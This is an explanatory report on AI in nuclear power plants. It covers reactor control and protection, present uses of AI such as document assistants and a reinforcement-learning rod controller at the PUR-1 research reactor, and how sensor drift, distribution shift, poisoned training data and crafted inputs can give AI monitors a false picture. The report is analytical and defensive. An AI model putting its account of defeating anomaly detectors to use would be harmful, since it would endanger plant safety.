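# AI in nuclear power plant operations: false pictures of the plant, paths to an accident, and the national-security case for limits on commercial use

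## How is a reactor controlled, and what could interfere with the picture of its state?

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat of fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slide into or out of the reactor core to keep this chain reaction steady. Water carries the heat away and makes the steam that turns a turbine. Nobody can look into a running core, so control room staff know its temperature, pressure, water level and power only through instruments and whatever processing lies between the instruments and the display.

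Artificial intelligence (AI) is starting to be used between a plant's instruments and the people who rely on them. Most of the tools so far handle documents or monitor equipment, though in July 2026 a model trained by trial and error also adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor in the United States. The worry is that such a system could give machines or operators a false picture of the reactor, and that the error could get past the plant's protections and lead to a severe accident. Some would treat this possibility as a national-security matter that justifies limits on what private companies may do. How well founded these concerns are depends first on how a plant measures its own state and what acts on the measurements.

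### Heat that does not stop

Inserting all the control rods ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the reactor keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay. This decay heat is several per cent of full power just after shutdown and fades over hours and days. A day later, a large reactor still gives off more than ten megawatts. Cooling has to continue for as long as the decay heat lasts. AMS's *RTD Cold Testing* (2022), a data sheet from a company that tests plant sensors, mentions that a separate system normally removes this heat during cold shutdown.

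The fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. In normal operation, the water at the cladding's surface absorbs heat very well, partly by forming small bubbles that the flow sweeps away. Past a certain point, steam blankets the metal, much less heat reaches the water, and the cladding gets hotter. Hot cladding can lose its ductility. According to training material from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the fuel rods stay intact only if the cladding remains ductile. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel itself melts. Engineers express the risk as a core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel.

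Cladding is the first of three barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. The second is the steel boundary of the cooling system, and the third is the containment building around it. These barriers are part of defence in depth, the principle of using several independent barriers and systems so that no single failure causes a release.

### One temperature, from the pipe to the control room

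Coolant temperature is one example of how operators and automatic systems learn a reactor's state from sensors. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes a common American design in which four loops of pipe carry hot water from the reactor to steam generators and return it cooler. Each loop contains resistance temperature detectors, sensors whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. One set covers a wide range and sends its readings only to displays. Another covers the narrower range of normal operation and sends its readings to the control and protection systems as well as the control room.

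Even when a temperature detector works correctly, the water it measures may no longer match the water in the core. Water in the hot pipe is not equally hot all the way round, so the design draws samples from three points on the pipe's circumference and mixes them before they reach the narrow-range detector. The mixing takes time, as does the water's journey from the core. According to NRC's *Westinghouse Four-Loop Design Transients*, a companion volume on how plants respond to disturbances, the temperature signal lags so far behind in a fast event that the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that holds the system's pressure, gives an earlier warning by rising as the coolant warms and expands. In *Surveillance of Flow in RTD Bypass Loops Used in Westinghouse Plants* (1983), NRC also alerted operators that low flow through the small pipes that bring water to the detectors could degrade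 the temperature measurements on which the protection system relies.

Electronics then use the readings to calculate a loop's average temperature and the temperature difference between its hot and cold sides. They may also filter a signal. One filter described in the NRC volume slows a water-level signal so that the controls do not react to brief swings. Another projects a falling steam pressure forward so that a safety switch acts sooner. In both cases, the equipment downstream responds to the processed value, not the measured one.

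The control system compares the average coolant temperature with a target that depends on the turbine's power output. When demand for electricity drops, the turbine takes less steam, and the reactor makes more heat than the plant removes. The coolant warms above its target, and the control system inserts rods into the core until heat production and removal match again. Operators watch the same temperatures on their panels and can switch the rods to manual control.

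These controls are only as reliable as their input. The NRC volume gives the example of a steam generator's level sensor that fails and reads too low. The control system opens the feedwater valve wider, as it should if the level were low, and sends too much water to a steam generator that had the right amount. The control system cannot distinguish a low level from a false low reading, and this was also true in plants that had no software.

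### Control against protection

The control system keeps the plant at its intended power, temperature, pressure and water level. The protection system is separate equipment that shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit and, in an accident, also starts the emergency cooling.

The chapter on protection in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes how the difference between hot-side and cold-side coolant temperature is used as a measure of reactor power. Circuits continuously calculate a safe limit for that difference, based on the average temperature, the pressure and the distribution of power between the top and bottom of the core. A channel signals for shutdown if its measured difference reaches the limit. When two channels do so, breakers open and cut power to the magnets and motors that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core under their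 own weight. Loss of electricity, the most likely fault, therefore leaves the system in a safe or at least acceptable state.

Several features of this arrangement matter for everything that follows.

Redundancy means having more channels than the function needs. The manual describes two to four instruments for each protective function, with separate wiring and power supplies, and two independent sets of logic, either of which can shut the reactor down alone. Diversity means using different methods for the same purpose. Generally, more than one kind of measurement would trigger protection against a given accident, so a fault confined to the temperature channels would not necessarily hide it. Operators also have a manual shutdown switch that does not depend on the automatic circuits.

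In this design, control and protection share the narrow-range temperature sensors. Isolating amplifiers send a one-way copy of the signal to the control side, so a short circuit or stray voltage in the control equipment cannot disturb the protection channel. A sensor fault still affects both systems. If a failed protection instrument upsets the plant enough to require a shutdown, the remaining channels must therefore be able to shut it down even if one of them also fails. Other designs separate the two systems further. NRC course notes on another American reactor type stress that its control and protection systems do not share temperature signals, and NRC (2011) states that the instruments used for ordinary control are not required for safe shutdown or for protecting the core.

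The NRC manual also shows how much reactor safety depends on the protection system. Failure of the system is involved in only 6.3% of the estimated core damage risk at Surry, a plant in Virginia, and 1.3% at Sequoyah in Tennessee. But if the system were certain to fail, the core damage frequency would be 1,300 times higher at Surry and 450 times higher at Sequoyah. The system's failure contributes little to the risk because it is so reliable, so anything that might make it less reliable deserves close scrutiny.

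Redundancy cannot deal with common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four channels fails one time in a hundred when called upon (its probability of failure on demand), and that any two working channels suffice. The function is lost only if three or more fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. Now suppose one channel failure in twenty has a cause that strikes all four. That alone contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or five in ten thousand, more than a hundred times as much. Adding a fifth and sixth channel would barely help. Common causes include a calibration error repeated on every sensor and a flaw in software that all four channels run. An AI model copied into each channel would be another.

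The usual safeguard against failure of the whole protection system is diversity, meaning a second, different system that can also start safety functions. One example is the "diverse actuation system" listed alongside the protection and control systems in the table of contents of NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a manual on a more computerised design.

### Four places for AI

Whether an AI tool matters for safety depends largely on where its output goes. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, including those of human operators. In Bye's scheme, the innermost layer of the loop is ordinary automatic control, the next is the safety equipment for emergency shutdown, and the outermost is the control room and its staff. Other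 work at the plant is outside the loop.

Maintenance and document tools are outside the control loop. They flag pumps that may be wearing out, or search thousands of reports on past events. The user is normally an engineer, who has time to check the answer before anyone works on the plant. Bye is relaxed about much of this, but has two reservations. A maintenance mistake can leave a fault that stays hidden until the faulty part is needed in an emergency. And a tool that searches old reports for engineers, however it is labelled, becomes part of the control loop once someone connects it to the control room for live advice.

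Advising operators is the mildest use of AI inside the loop. A disturbance can set off so many alarms at once that operators fall back on recognising patterns, and an AI system could sort the alarms or suggest a diagnosis. It would not move valves itself and would affect the plant only through the operators who read its output. Bye leaves open whether such a system would have to be right every time or could merely offer possible causes for the operators to examine.

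When AI is used for control, its output goes straight to equipment. Bye gives an example from the chemical industry, where a learned controller held the level of a tank that a conventional controller could not manage. He argues that such a component would be tolerable in a nuclear plant if its inputs and outputs were restricted so that engineers could test it for its exact purpose, and if back-up safety systems limited the consequences of a failure. The most extreme case is a plant that AI runs without a control room. Bye can imagine this for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a reactor on the moon, where the worst case might be acceptable, but he expects ordinary plants to still need some human oversight.

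He considers AI least ready for use in protection. Nuclear engineers have been wary even of conventional digital equipment there, and have relied on diversity, analogue back-ups and formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. He sees one possible role for AI, working in parallel with a traditional system that carries the whole safety claim. This is reasonable, but only if the AI cannot delay or block the traditional system.

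The kind of AI matters as well as where it is used. A machine-learning model for plant monitoring typically takes a fixed set of numbers and returns a fixed set of numbers. An NRC comparison of such methods trained its models on readings from four water-level sensors on one steam generator, taken while all four worked correctly. A later reading that departs from the model's prediction suggests a sensor fault. In *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts neural networks for this kind of monitoring among the classic uses in a field of research several decades old, and large language models among the newer developments.

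A large language model takes almost any kind of text and generates more text, which is sometimes fluent but false. Bye uses this to distinguish language models from other machine-learning algorithms, which he says can to some extent pass a test that the same input always gives the same output, whereas nobody can fully trust a language model. The distinction is real but a little too simple, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and one that keeps learning in service is no longer even repeatable. The range of possible inputs is probably a firmer difference. Engineers can specify the limits of four level signals and test across them, but they cannot do that for every question an operator might type.

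### Three ways to get the picture wrong

In this report, "perceptual interference" means anything that gives an AI system or an operator a false picture of the plant's state, whether through a fault, an error or an attack. The term has no settled meaning in nuclear engineering or AI research. The problem is older than the use of AI in plants, as operators at Three Mile Island misjudged how much water their reactor held in 1979. With an AI system in the plant, it can take three forms.

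*False data reaches the AI.* When too little water flows past a temperature detector, its reading lags behind the actual temperature, and a model that calculates correctly is still working from an outdated number. An attacker who deliberately altered the signal on its way to the model would produce the same kind of error.

*The AI misreads true data.* A model that learned how a healthy pump behaves at full power could mistake a growing fault for normal variation when the same pump runs at low power for an unusual period. Checking the sensors would not reveal the error, because their readings are accurate.

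*The AI's output distorts what operators believe.* For example, an alarm filter might rank forty alarms and put the one that indicates a small leak near the bottom. The data are correct and the ranking may be sensible on average, but the crew spends its first minutes on something else. Bye points out that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right, so better accuracy alone would not solve the problem.

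These forms of interference can also combine. For example, a model that receives readings from a drifting sensor may report that conditions are normal, and an operator who relies on that report may miss drift they would have noticed on the raw display.

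## What does AI do in nuclear plants today, and how close is it to the controls?

Commercial nuclear plants use AI mainly to search documents, sort paperwork and forecast how equipment and fuel will behave. People read the results and decide what to do. The best-known recent case of a learned model moving a control rod comes from a university research reactor. The table lists uses from the furthest from the control loop to the nearest.

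| Use | What it reads | What it produces | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search (NIVA) | Regulations, standards, technical reports, reports of past events | Answers with citations | Engineers and other plant staff |
| Sorting of defect reports (Nuclearn) | Problem reports that staff write | A suggested category and priority | Staff who manage repairs |
| Support for weld inspection | Ultrasonic scans of metal | Marks on places that may contain a flaw | Qualified inspectors |
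| Forecasts of thermal limits (Blue Wave) | Data from earlier fuel cycles, plans for the next one | Expected margin to the limits | Engineers who plan the fuel and rod positions |
| Fault diagnosis (in development) | Plant records or sensor readings | Possible causes of a fault | Engineers and operators |
| PUR-1 experiment | Live reactor data | Instructions to move a rod | An auxiliary control rod |

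### Documents and defect reports

In 2026, nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States received an offer to integrate AI into their operations, and most of the offers were accepted. The figure comes from an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length. "Operations" here covers all the work of a plant, and much of that is paperwork. Staff have to record how they respond to any problem, from a cracked sidewalk to a fault in the reactor. According to the article, people supervise the language models from two suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, and the models are kept well away from running the plant itself.

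Atomic Canyon, a Californian startup, developed the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. NIVA has been available across the North American fleet since August 2026. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), it combines models trained on public NRC documents with the industry's private records, such as corrective procedures for equipment.

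One of NIVA's two assistants answers plain-language questions from regulations, standards and technical reports. The other searches reports of past events. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) says both use FERMI, a family of search models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International classes these as sentence-embedding models, which convert each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. A search for "pump would not start" can therefore find a report that mentions only a motor that failed to energise. A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages and cites them.

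The citations let a user check whether the answer matches its sources. They help less if the search missed the most important report, because nothing in the answer would point to it.

Public evidence of NIVA's accuracy is limited. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides from March, labels every screenshot as unverified output. The assistants went through a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants. Nuclear Engineering International claims that an earlier installation at Diablo Canyon in California proved the technology could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no error rate. A fleet that shares one assistant would also share its mistakes, and dependence on one supplier also has national-security implications.

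Nuclearn began at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* recounts that its founders worked there and experimented with ways to streamline repetitive tasks. Sorting defect reports is such a task. When a worker reports a leaking seal or a missing label, someone has to decide how urgent the problem is and who should deal with it. Software can suggest both. A mistake is usually harmless, unless it gives a serious defect low priority.

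Nuclearn counts more than 65 US partners, including many existing plants and NuScale, a developer of small reactors. In October 2026, Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions were integrating AI into the simulators on which operators train. These simulators don't control anything in the plant, but they shape what operators expect to see on their instruments.

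AI also helps people design and license new reactors. During an October 2026 tour of the Natrium reactor project in Wyoming, Bill Gates, who founded its developer TerraPower, said the company used AI to check plans and designs. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) also interviewed Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. His team uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. He estimated that it gets them 70 to 90% of the way, and said the expert remains responsible for the result. This work happens years before a reactor starts, but safety documents help set the limits that its protection system will later enforce, so an error the expert misses could last a long time.

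### Welds and fuel

Some models analyze measurements instead of text. To check a weld, inspectors send ultrasound into the metal and look for echoes from cracks. Nearly all the data from a scan comes from intact metal, and a model can mark the few places that need a closer look. A qualified inspector then decides whether a marked echo comes from a flaw. The main danger is that the model will miss a flaw, especially if the inspector has gotten used to checking only the marked places.

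Forecasts of thermal limits come closer to the reactor. These limits cap the heat from each part of the fuel so that steam does not blanket the cladding. Before a reactor restarts with fresh fuel, engineers plan where each fuel assembly will go and how the control rods will move over the next year or two. Physics software predicts how far the plan will keep the fuel from the limits. The predictions differ somewhat from what the plant's monitoring computer later calculates from live measurements. Blue Wave, an American company that works with Constellation and Southern Nuclear, uses machine learning on past operating data to make the forecasts more accurate.

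If a forecast is too pessimistic, the plant may load more fresh fuel than it needs. If it is too optimistic, the core gets close to its limits sooner than planned, and operators have to change the rod positions or reduce power. The monitoring computer would normally reveal that the forecast was too optimistic, because it calculates the margin to those limits without using the forecast. That check would be weaker if a plant used the same model, or the same flawed data, for both forecasting and monitoring.

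### Diagnosing faults

The next assistant planned for NIVA would bring a language model closer to the equipment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it would suggest what may have failed and guide staff through the problem step by step, with citations to check before they touch any equipment. Austin's slides listed this module for the second quarter of 2026. In August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year.

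How close this tool is to the controls depends on who uses it. It is a maintenance aid when an engineer uses it to repair a spare pump, but it is part of the control loop when an operator uses it just after the main pump has stopped.

Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research on a similar problem at Argonne National Laboratory, another US government research centre. Engineers there combined a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID with generative AI to present diagnoses in a form operators can easily understand. If PRO-AID does the reasoning and the language model only explains the result, engineers can test the diagnosis separately. A poor explanation of a correct diagnosis could still mislead an operator.

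### A model moves a control rod

PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, dates from 1962 and makes no electricity. In 2019 it became the first reactor in the United States with a fully digital safety and control system, according to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*. Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing* compares the reactor's power to that of about ten microwave ovens, or roughly ten kilowatts.

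The Purdue team prepared for AI control in stages. In 2023 it built a digital twin, a computer model that updates with live data from the reactor's sensors. An AI program tested on the twin predicted changes in power with 99% accuracy. In 2025 the team demonstrated secure communications.

In July 2026, researchers from Purdue, the University of Illinois and Idaho National Laboratory connected the reactor in Indiana to high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud in Virginia (Idaho National Laboratory, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The team calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions to the reactor through DeepLynx, the laboratory's data and control platform.

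The researchers began with an automatic control loop that adjusted the reactor's power without AI. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a score which ones work. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand.

Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's computing and AI division, said the reactor's own safety systems "always have the final say in this experiment". The narrow task and the separate safety systems broadly meet Bye's conditions for a learned controller.

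The test was a real step, but the public account of it is incomplete. The laboratory presents it as a first without qualification, whereas *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) calls it a first for the United States. The laboratory's announcement gives no figures for how long the model ran, how large its adjustments were or whether it did better than the automatic loop alone. Evidently a learned model can help hold a small reactor steady, but it is still unclear whether the learning brought any benefit.

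### Why a power reactor is harder

Shutting down PUR-1 removes almost all of the danger because such a small reactor produces very little decay heat. Even a day after shutdown, a large power reactor's decay heat is about a thousand times PUR-1's full power. The large reactor's protection system can override a bad instruction by dropping the control rods, but the plant then depends on cooling for days. If the same bad instruction or false data has also disturbed the cooling, dropping the rods is not enough to make the plant safe.

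The control task is also different. At ten kilowatts, the fuel and water barely warm up, so a controller mostly has to learn how the rod's position affects the power. In a power reactor, a rise in power heats the fuel and coolant, which in turn changes the power. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up and decays over many hours, so a rod movement in the morning can affect the core in the evening. Power can also shift from one part of a large core to another while the total stays the same.

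A model that learned to control PUR-1 would have encountered little of this. Engineers could train a new one on a simulator of a power reactor, but its behaviour in an emergency would depend on how well the simulator reproduces severe disturbances, and real plants provide very little data on those. Engineers can more easily carry over from PUR-1 their experience of linking a reactor to distant computers, including what happens when the link is slow or fails.

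### Plans for more autonomy

The US Energy Department is backing much broader uses of AI than small adjustments to a research reactor. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a project to use AI in designing, licensing, building and operating reactors. In February 2026, when it announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, the lab said the project aimed to deploy reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026). In July the department selected Prometheus for $60 million over three years, the largest investment among 278 projects. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* lists reactor companies, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business among the project's 32 partners, and notes that the department still had to negotiate terms before paying any money. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment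 Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the department that also aims to automate reactor control.

Official descriptions of Prometheus promise "human-in-the-loop workflows". This could mean that a person approves every action, or only that a person watches and can step in, so the phrase does not rule out AI control under human supervision. The laboratory says the PUR-1 test directly advances the same effort, and in that test nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The cost target also makes such control plausible, since staff account for a large share of a plant's operating costs.

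In December 2025, Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, showed a slide at an IAEA symposium in Vienna that projected less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, told the outlet that the department's plans showed a concerted effort to move away from having humans in the loop. She called this unheard of in other safety-critical fields, which usually emphasise meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety expert who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people would lose the know-how to respond.

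It is unclear what the 5% measures. If it counts individual adjustments, the figure is less radical than it looks, because conventional automatic controls already make most of them when a plant runs steadily. Bahran's spoken remarks about operation also described AI that interprets data and recommends actions, which is advice rather than control. Khlaaf and Guerra's argument is stronger for emergencies. The slide covered only normal operation, so people would presumably still have to take over when something went wrong, with less practice than operators have now.

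China has similar ambitions. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented its plans for the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES) at an AI conference in Shanghai. ADANES is a type of reactor, although *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) treats it as an AI system. The core of an accelerator-driven reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A particle accelerator supplies the missing neutrons, and the reaction dies away once the beam stops. The core still needs cooling afterwards because of its decay heat.

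One of the five layers of AI planned for ADANES is control of the physical system, which would put AI inside the control loop. Another is "continuous evolution". If that means the models keep changing while the reactor runs, tests done before start-up would gradually lose their value. ADANES's AI is still a plan, and China is developing a platform on which engineers could verify the technology.

The economic case for autonomy is strongest for microreactors, very small reactors that could power remote places. A large plant sells enough electricity to pay for a large staff, but a microreactor does not. If, for example, keeping two operators on duty around the clock takes ten people, a 1,000-megawatt plant produces 100 megawatts per person, while a 5-megawatt microreactor produces half a megawatt. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) profiles Lauren Fortier, a doctoral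 student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once supervised the nuclear plant on a US aircraft carrier and now works on remote operation.

Stylianos Chatzidakis, who leads the digital-twin work at PUR-1, suggests that staff in one control room could monitor several reactors from hundreds or thousands of miles away. Rules on licensed operators would have to allow this, but it would not necessarily require machine learning, as the first stage of the PUR-1 test showed. The crew would depend entirely on the data transmitted from the reactors, whereas operators at a conventional plant who doubt a pump reading can send a colleague to look at the pump.

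### What the vendors say

Companies that sell AI to existing plants describe a more modest future. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told Axios that AI should help workers do more and never replace them. ITHome's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports that he also thinks machines should not make decisions that could affect a plant's operation, and that people will stay involved for a very long time. Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom likewise says in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Энергия атома и сила кода* that AI assists the operator and people always make the final decisions on safety.

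These statements fit what the companies sell today, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. But they describe intentions, which a company can change, and Atomic Canyon does not speak for the laboratories and governments that are working on AI control of reactors. Ritter, for example, expects that a sufficiently accurate model of a reactor will eventually allow AI to help operate it safely.

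The line between informing a decision and making one is also less clear than Lauderdale suggests. If his company's troubleshooting assistant lists three possible causes of a fault and staff check only those three, the assistant has influenced the plant's operation without making a decision.

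## How can an AI system get a false picture of the plant?

The output of an AI tool depends on the data it receives and the data its developers used to train it. Either can be wrong because of ordinary faults or tampering. Plants and researchers look for these errors in much the same way, by comparing each measurement with a prediction.

### Measured minus predicted

A monitoring model calculates what a signal should be. Software then subtracts this prediction from the measurement, and the difference is called the residual:

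residual = measured value − predicted value

Suppose a model predicts a coolant temperature of 300.0 °C and the detector reads 300.4 °C. The residual is 0.4 °C, so software with an alarm threshold of 1 °C raises no alarm. If the reading climbs to 301.3 °C while the prediction stays at 300.0 °C, the residual is 1.3 °C and the software raises an alarm.

A model can predict a reading from other readings taken at the same moment, since temperature, pressure, flow and power depend on one another. It can also forecast the next few seconds from recent readings. Engineers usually train both kinds of model only on data from normal operation, because they have plenty of it and very little from accidents or attacks.

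A large residual shows only that the measurement and the prediction disagree. The sensor may have failed, the plant may have changed, or the model may be wrong. The residual can also be small when something is wrong, because the measurement and the prediction can be off in the same direction.

Choosing the threshold involves a compromise. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector successful if it raises the alarm before the false reading is far enough from the truth to cause harm. Smaller errors can go unnoticed. This definition is sensible for sudden events but works less well for errors that last. If a power reading is 1% too low for a year, operators may run the reactor 1% above its intended power throughout.

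Lowering the threshold catches smaller errors but also produces more false alarms. Imagine a detector that checks the data once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of normal minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the detector gives about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year. If there is one real attack in that year, nearly every alarm the staff investigate will be false, even if the detector never misses an attack. (Too many alarms cause problems of their own in a control room.)

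Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. The rate would drop to about one a week if false alarms in successive minutes were independent, but they usually aren't, because whatever caused the first is often still present a minute later.

### Sensors that drift or fail

The most ordinary cause of a false picture is a bad sensor. A typical pressurised-water reactor has 16 to 32 resistance temperature detectors and 50 to 200 pressure transmitters, according to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, a report from PNNL, a US government laboratory. Age, heat and radiation can change the material inside a sensor, which changes its reading. According to the same report, mistakes in calibrating and reinstalling sensors during maintenance are also known to damage healthy ones.

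When a sensor fails outright, its reading may jump to the end of its scale, which is easy to notice. Drift is harder to spot because the error grows slowly over months, and each reading the model receives is plausible.

Some forecasting models can't detect slow drift in a sensor. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 °C a week, its reading changes by less than a millionth of a degree in five seconds. A model that forecasts the next five seconds from the sensor's own recent readings starts from the drifted value each time, so its forecast drifts too and the residual (the difference between the reading and the forecast) stays near zero. Comparing the sensor's readings with those of other sensors is a better way to detect the drift.

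The simplest comparison uses the median, the middle value of three channels. Suppose three detectors in the same water read 299.9, 300.0 and 300.1 °C, giving a median of 300.0 °C. If the first detector drifts up to 304.0 °C, the median rises only to 300.1 °C, while the average rises to 301.4 °C. A control system that uses the median can therefore tolerate one bad channel.

If the third detector also drifts, to 303.5 °C, the readings are 304.0, 300.0 and 303.5 °C, and the median is 303.5 °C. The one accurate detector now looks like the faulty one. A model that predicts each channel from the other two would raise an alarm about the accurate detector. If all three drifted together, it would raise no alarm.

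Such a common-cause failure is quite possible, because sensors of the same type and age, in the same conditions, may well drift together. NRC research on drift monitoring concluded that a running plant can use the normal outputs of its instruments to detect drift, but that the method has to account for common-cause problems and separate changes in the sensor from changes in the plant. An older NRC study used 529 reports of instrument faults from 1976 to 1978 to estimate the rate of events that disable every instrument assembly in a system.

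Physical calibration can reveal shared drift. A technician disconnects a pressure transmitter from the process, applies a series of known pressures and records the readings. Plants usually calibrate sensors every 18 to 24 months, when they stop to refuel, according to *Online Sensor Calibration Assessment in Nuclear Power Systems*. A sensor that starts to drift soon after refuelling may therefore give wrong readings for more than a year.

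PNNL sees monitoring sensors during operation as a way to recalibrate only those that need it and calibrate the rest less often. It expects advanced reactors to run for four to six years or longer between refuellings, often in harsher conditions that may cause new kinds of degradation. Fewer calibrations would bring real savings and reduce the number of sensors damaged by maintenance. But a plant that replaced physical calibration with comparison between sensors would lose its best check against several sensors drifting together. It would be safer to keep calibrating at least one sensor in each group against a known reference.

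### Conditions missing from the training data

A model can also be wrong when every sensor is accurate, because conditions in the plant can differ from those in its training data. This difference is called distribution shift. During a rare transient, a fast change in the plant's state, the model receives accurate readings from conditions for which it had few or no training examples. An ordinary neural network still outputs a number, and it has no built-in mechanism to make that number look less precise or less certain when the conditions are unfamiliar.

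The water level and pressure in the pressuriser normally rise together when the coolant warms. But if steam leaks from the top of the pressuriser, the level can rise while the pressure falls. A model trained on normal operation might have learned that a high level means there is plenty of water in the system, which would be wrong during such a leak.

The IAEA warns that the usual way of testing a model may not reveal this weakness. Developers normally set aside part of their data for testing, so if the records contain no major leaks, the test won't include any either. High accuracy can also be misleading when faults are rare. If a fault is present in one minute out of 10,000, software that always reports "normal" is right 99.99% of the time but never detects the fault.

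Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, trained a model on 47 runs of PUR-1, Purdue's small research reactor. The runs covered start-up, steady power and normal shutdown. Even for this small reactor, they were not enough for the model to reproduce an emergency shutdown, when signals change much faster, so the team trained it further on recordings of 24 emergency shutdowns. Dahm and colleagues had more success on the same reactor with the simpler task of forecasting the neutron count. Their model gave few false alarms on emergency shutdowns.

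Major leaks are too rare in power plants to provide enough training data, so developers have to use simulations. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) recommends virtual plants for new reactors because operators have so little experience of accidents in those reactors. The IAEA accepts artificial data for early development but considers it a poor basis for final tests. A model might learn some quirk of the simulator, do very well on more data from that simulator, and fail in the real plant.

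Software can compare incoming data with the range of the training data and warn when the model is extrapolating. It needs to check combinations of signals as well as each signal separately. In the pressuriser example, the level and the pressure might each be within their usual ranges, and only the combination would be strange. A check on combinations would catch this, but operators would then lose the model's help when they most needed it. The IAEA suggests restricting a model to the range in which tests have shown it to be reliable, or telling operators to take over outside that range.

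Distribution shift can also happen slowly. When a plant replaces a pump or its equipment ages, last year's normal data no longer describes the plant. A rise in residuals across many signals may reveal the change, provided that staff find out what changed before they retrain the model on the new data.

### Errors in the training data

Retraining is risky because a monitoring model treats whatever is in its training data as normal. If a sensor was already drifting when the plant recorded the data, the model may later fail to flag the same error or, after someone repairs the sensor, raise an alarm about the correct reading.

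In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such errors can do. They trained 11 kinds of detector on supposedly normal records from a water-treatment testbed, to which they added records of attacks on the same testbed, equal to 1% to 10% of the normal data. This kind of contamination could happen if someone exported the wrong dates from an archive or deliberately altered the data.

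Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detector scores 1. When attack records equal to 1% of the normal data were mixed into the training data, a detector that compares each record with the most similar examples fell from 0.85 to 0.34. The neural network with the best score on clean data fell from 0.88 to 0.44. A much simpler method, principal component analysis, lost at most 0.05 in any test, but it started at 0.81 and missed about 31% of attack records even when its training data was clean.

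The nearest-example detector is vulnerable because it raises an alarm only when new data is unlike anything in its training set, so a few attack records in that set can keep it from detecting similar attacks. Principal component analysis learns broad relationships between signals, which a few bad records hardly change.

The exact figures may not carry over to a nuclear plant. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the records into training and test data at random, so an attack record in the training data could come from a moment just before or after one in the test data. This probably made the nearest-example detectors look more fragile than they would be against a new attack. On the other hand, they did not search for the most damaging records to add, as a capable attacker might. The general finding is more likely to hold. The detector that does best on clean data may not be the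 best choice for someone who cannot vouch for their data.

The researchers also kept their test data clean, which let them see the damage. If a plant took both its training data and its test data from the same faulty archive, the test would count the model's mistake as the correct answer. To find the error, engineers would need independently checked records and a history of where each part of the training data came from.

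### Small changes crafted to fool a model

Someone can alter inputs to exploit a model even if it was trained on good data. Small changes chosen for their effect on that particular model can change its answer, even though the signal looks almost the same to a person.

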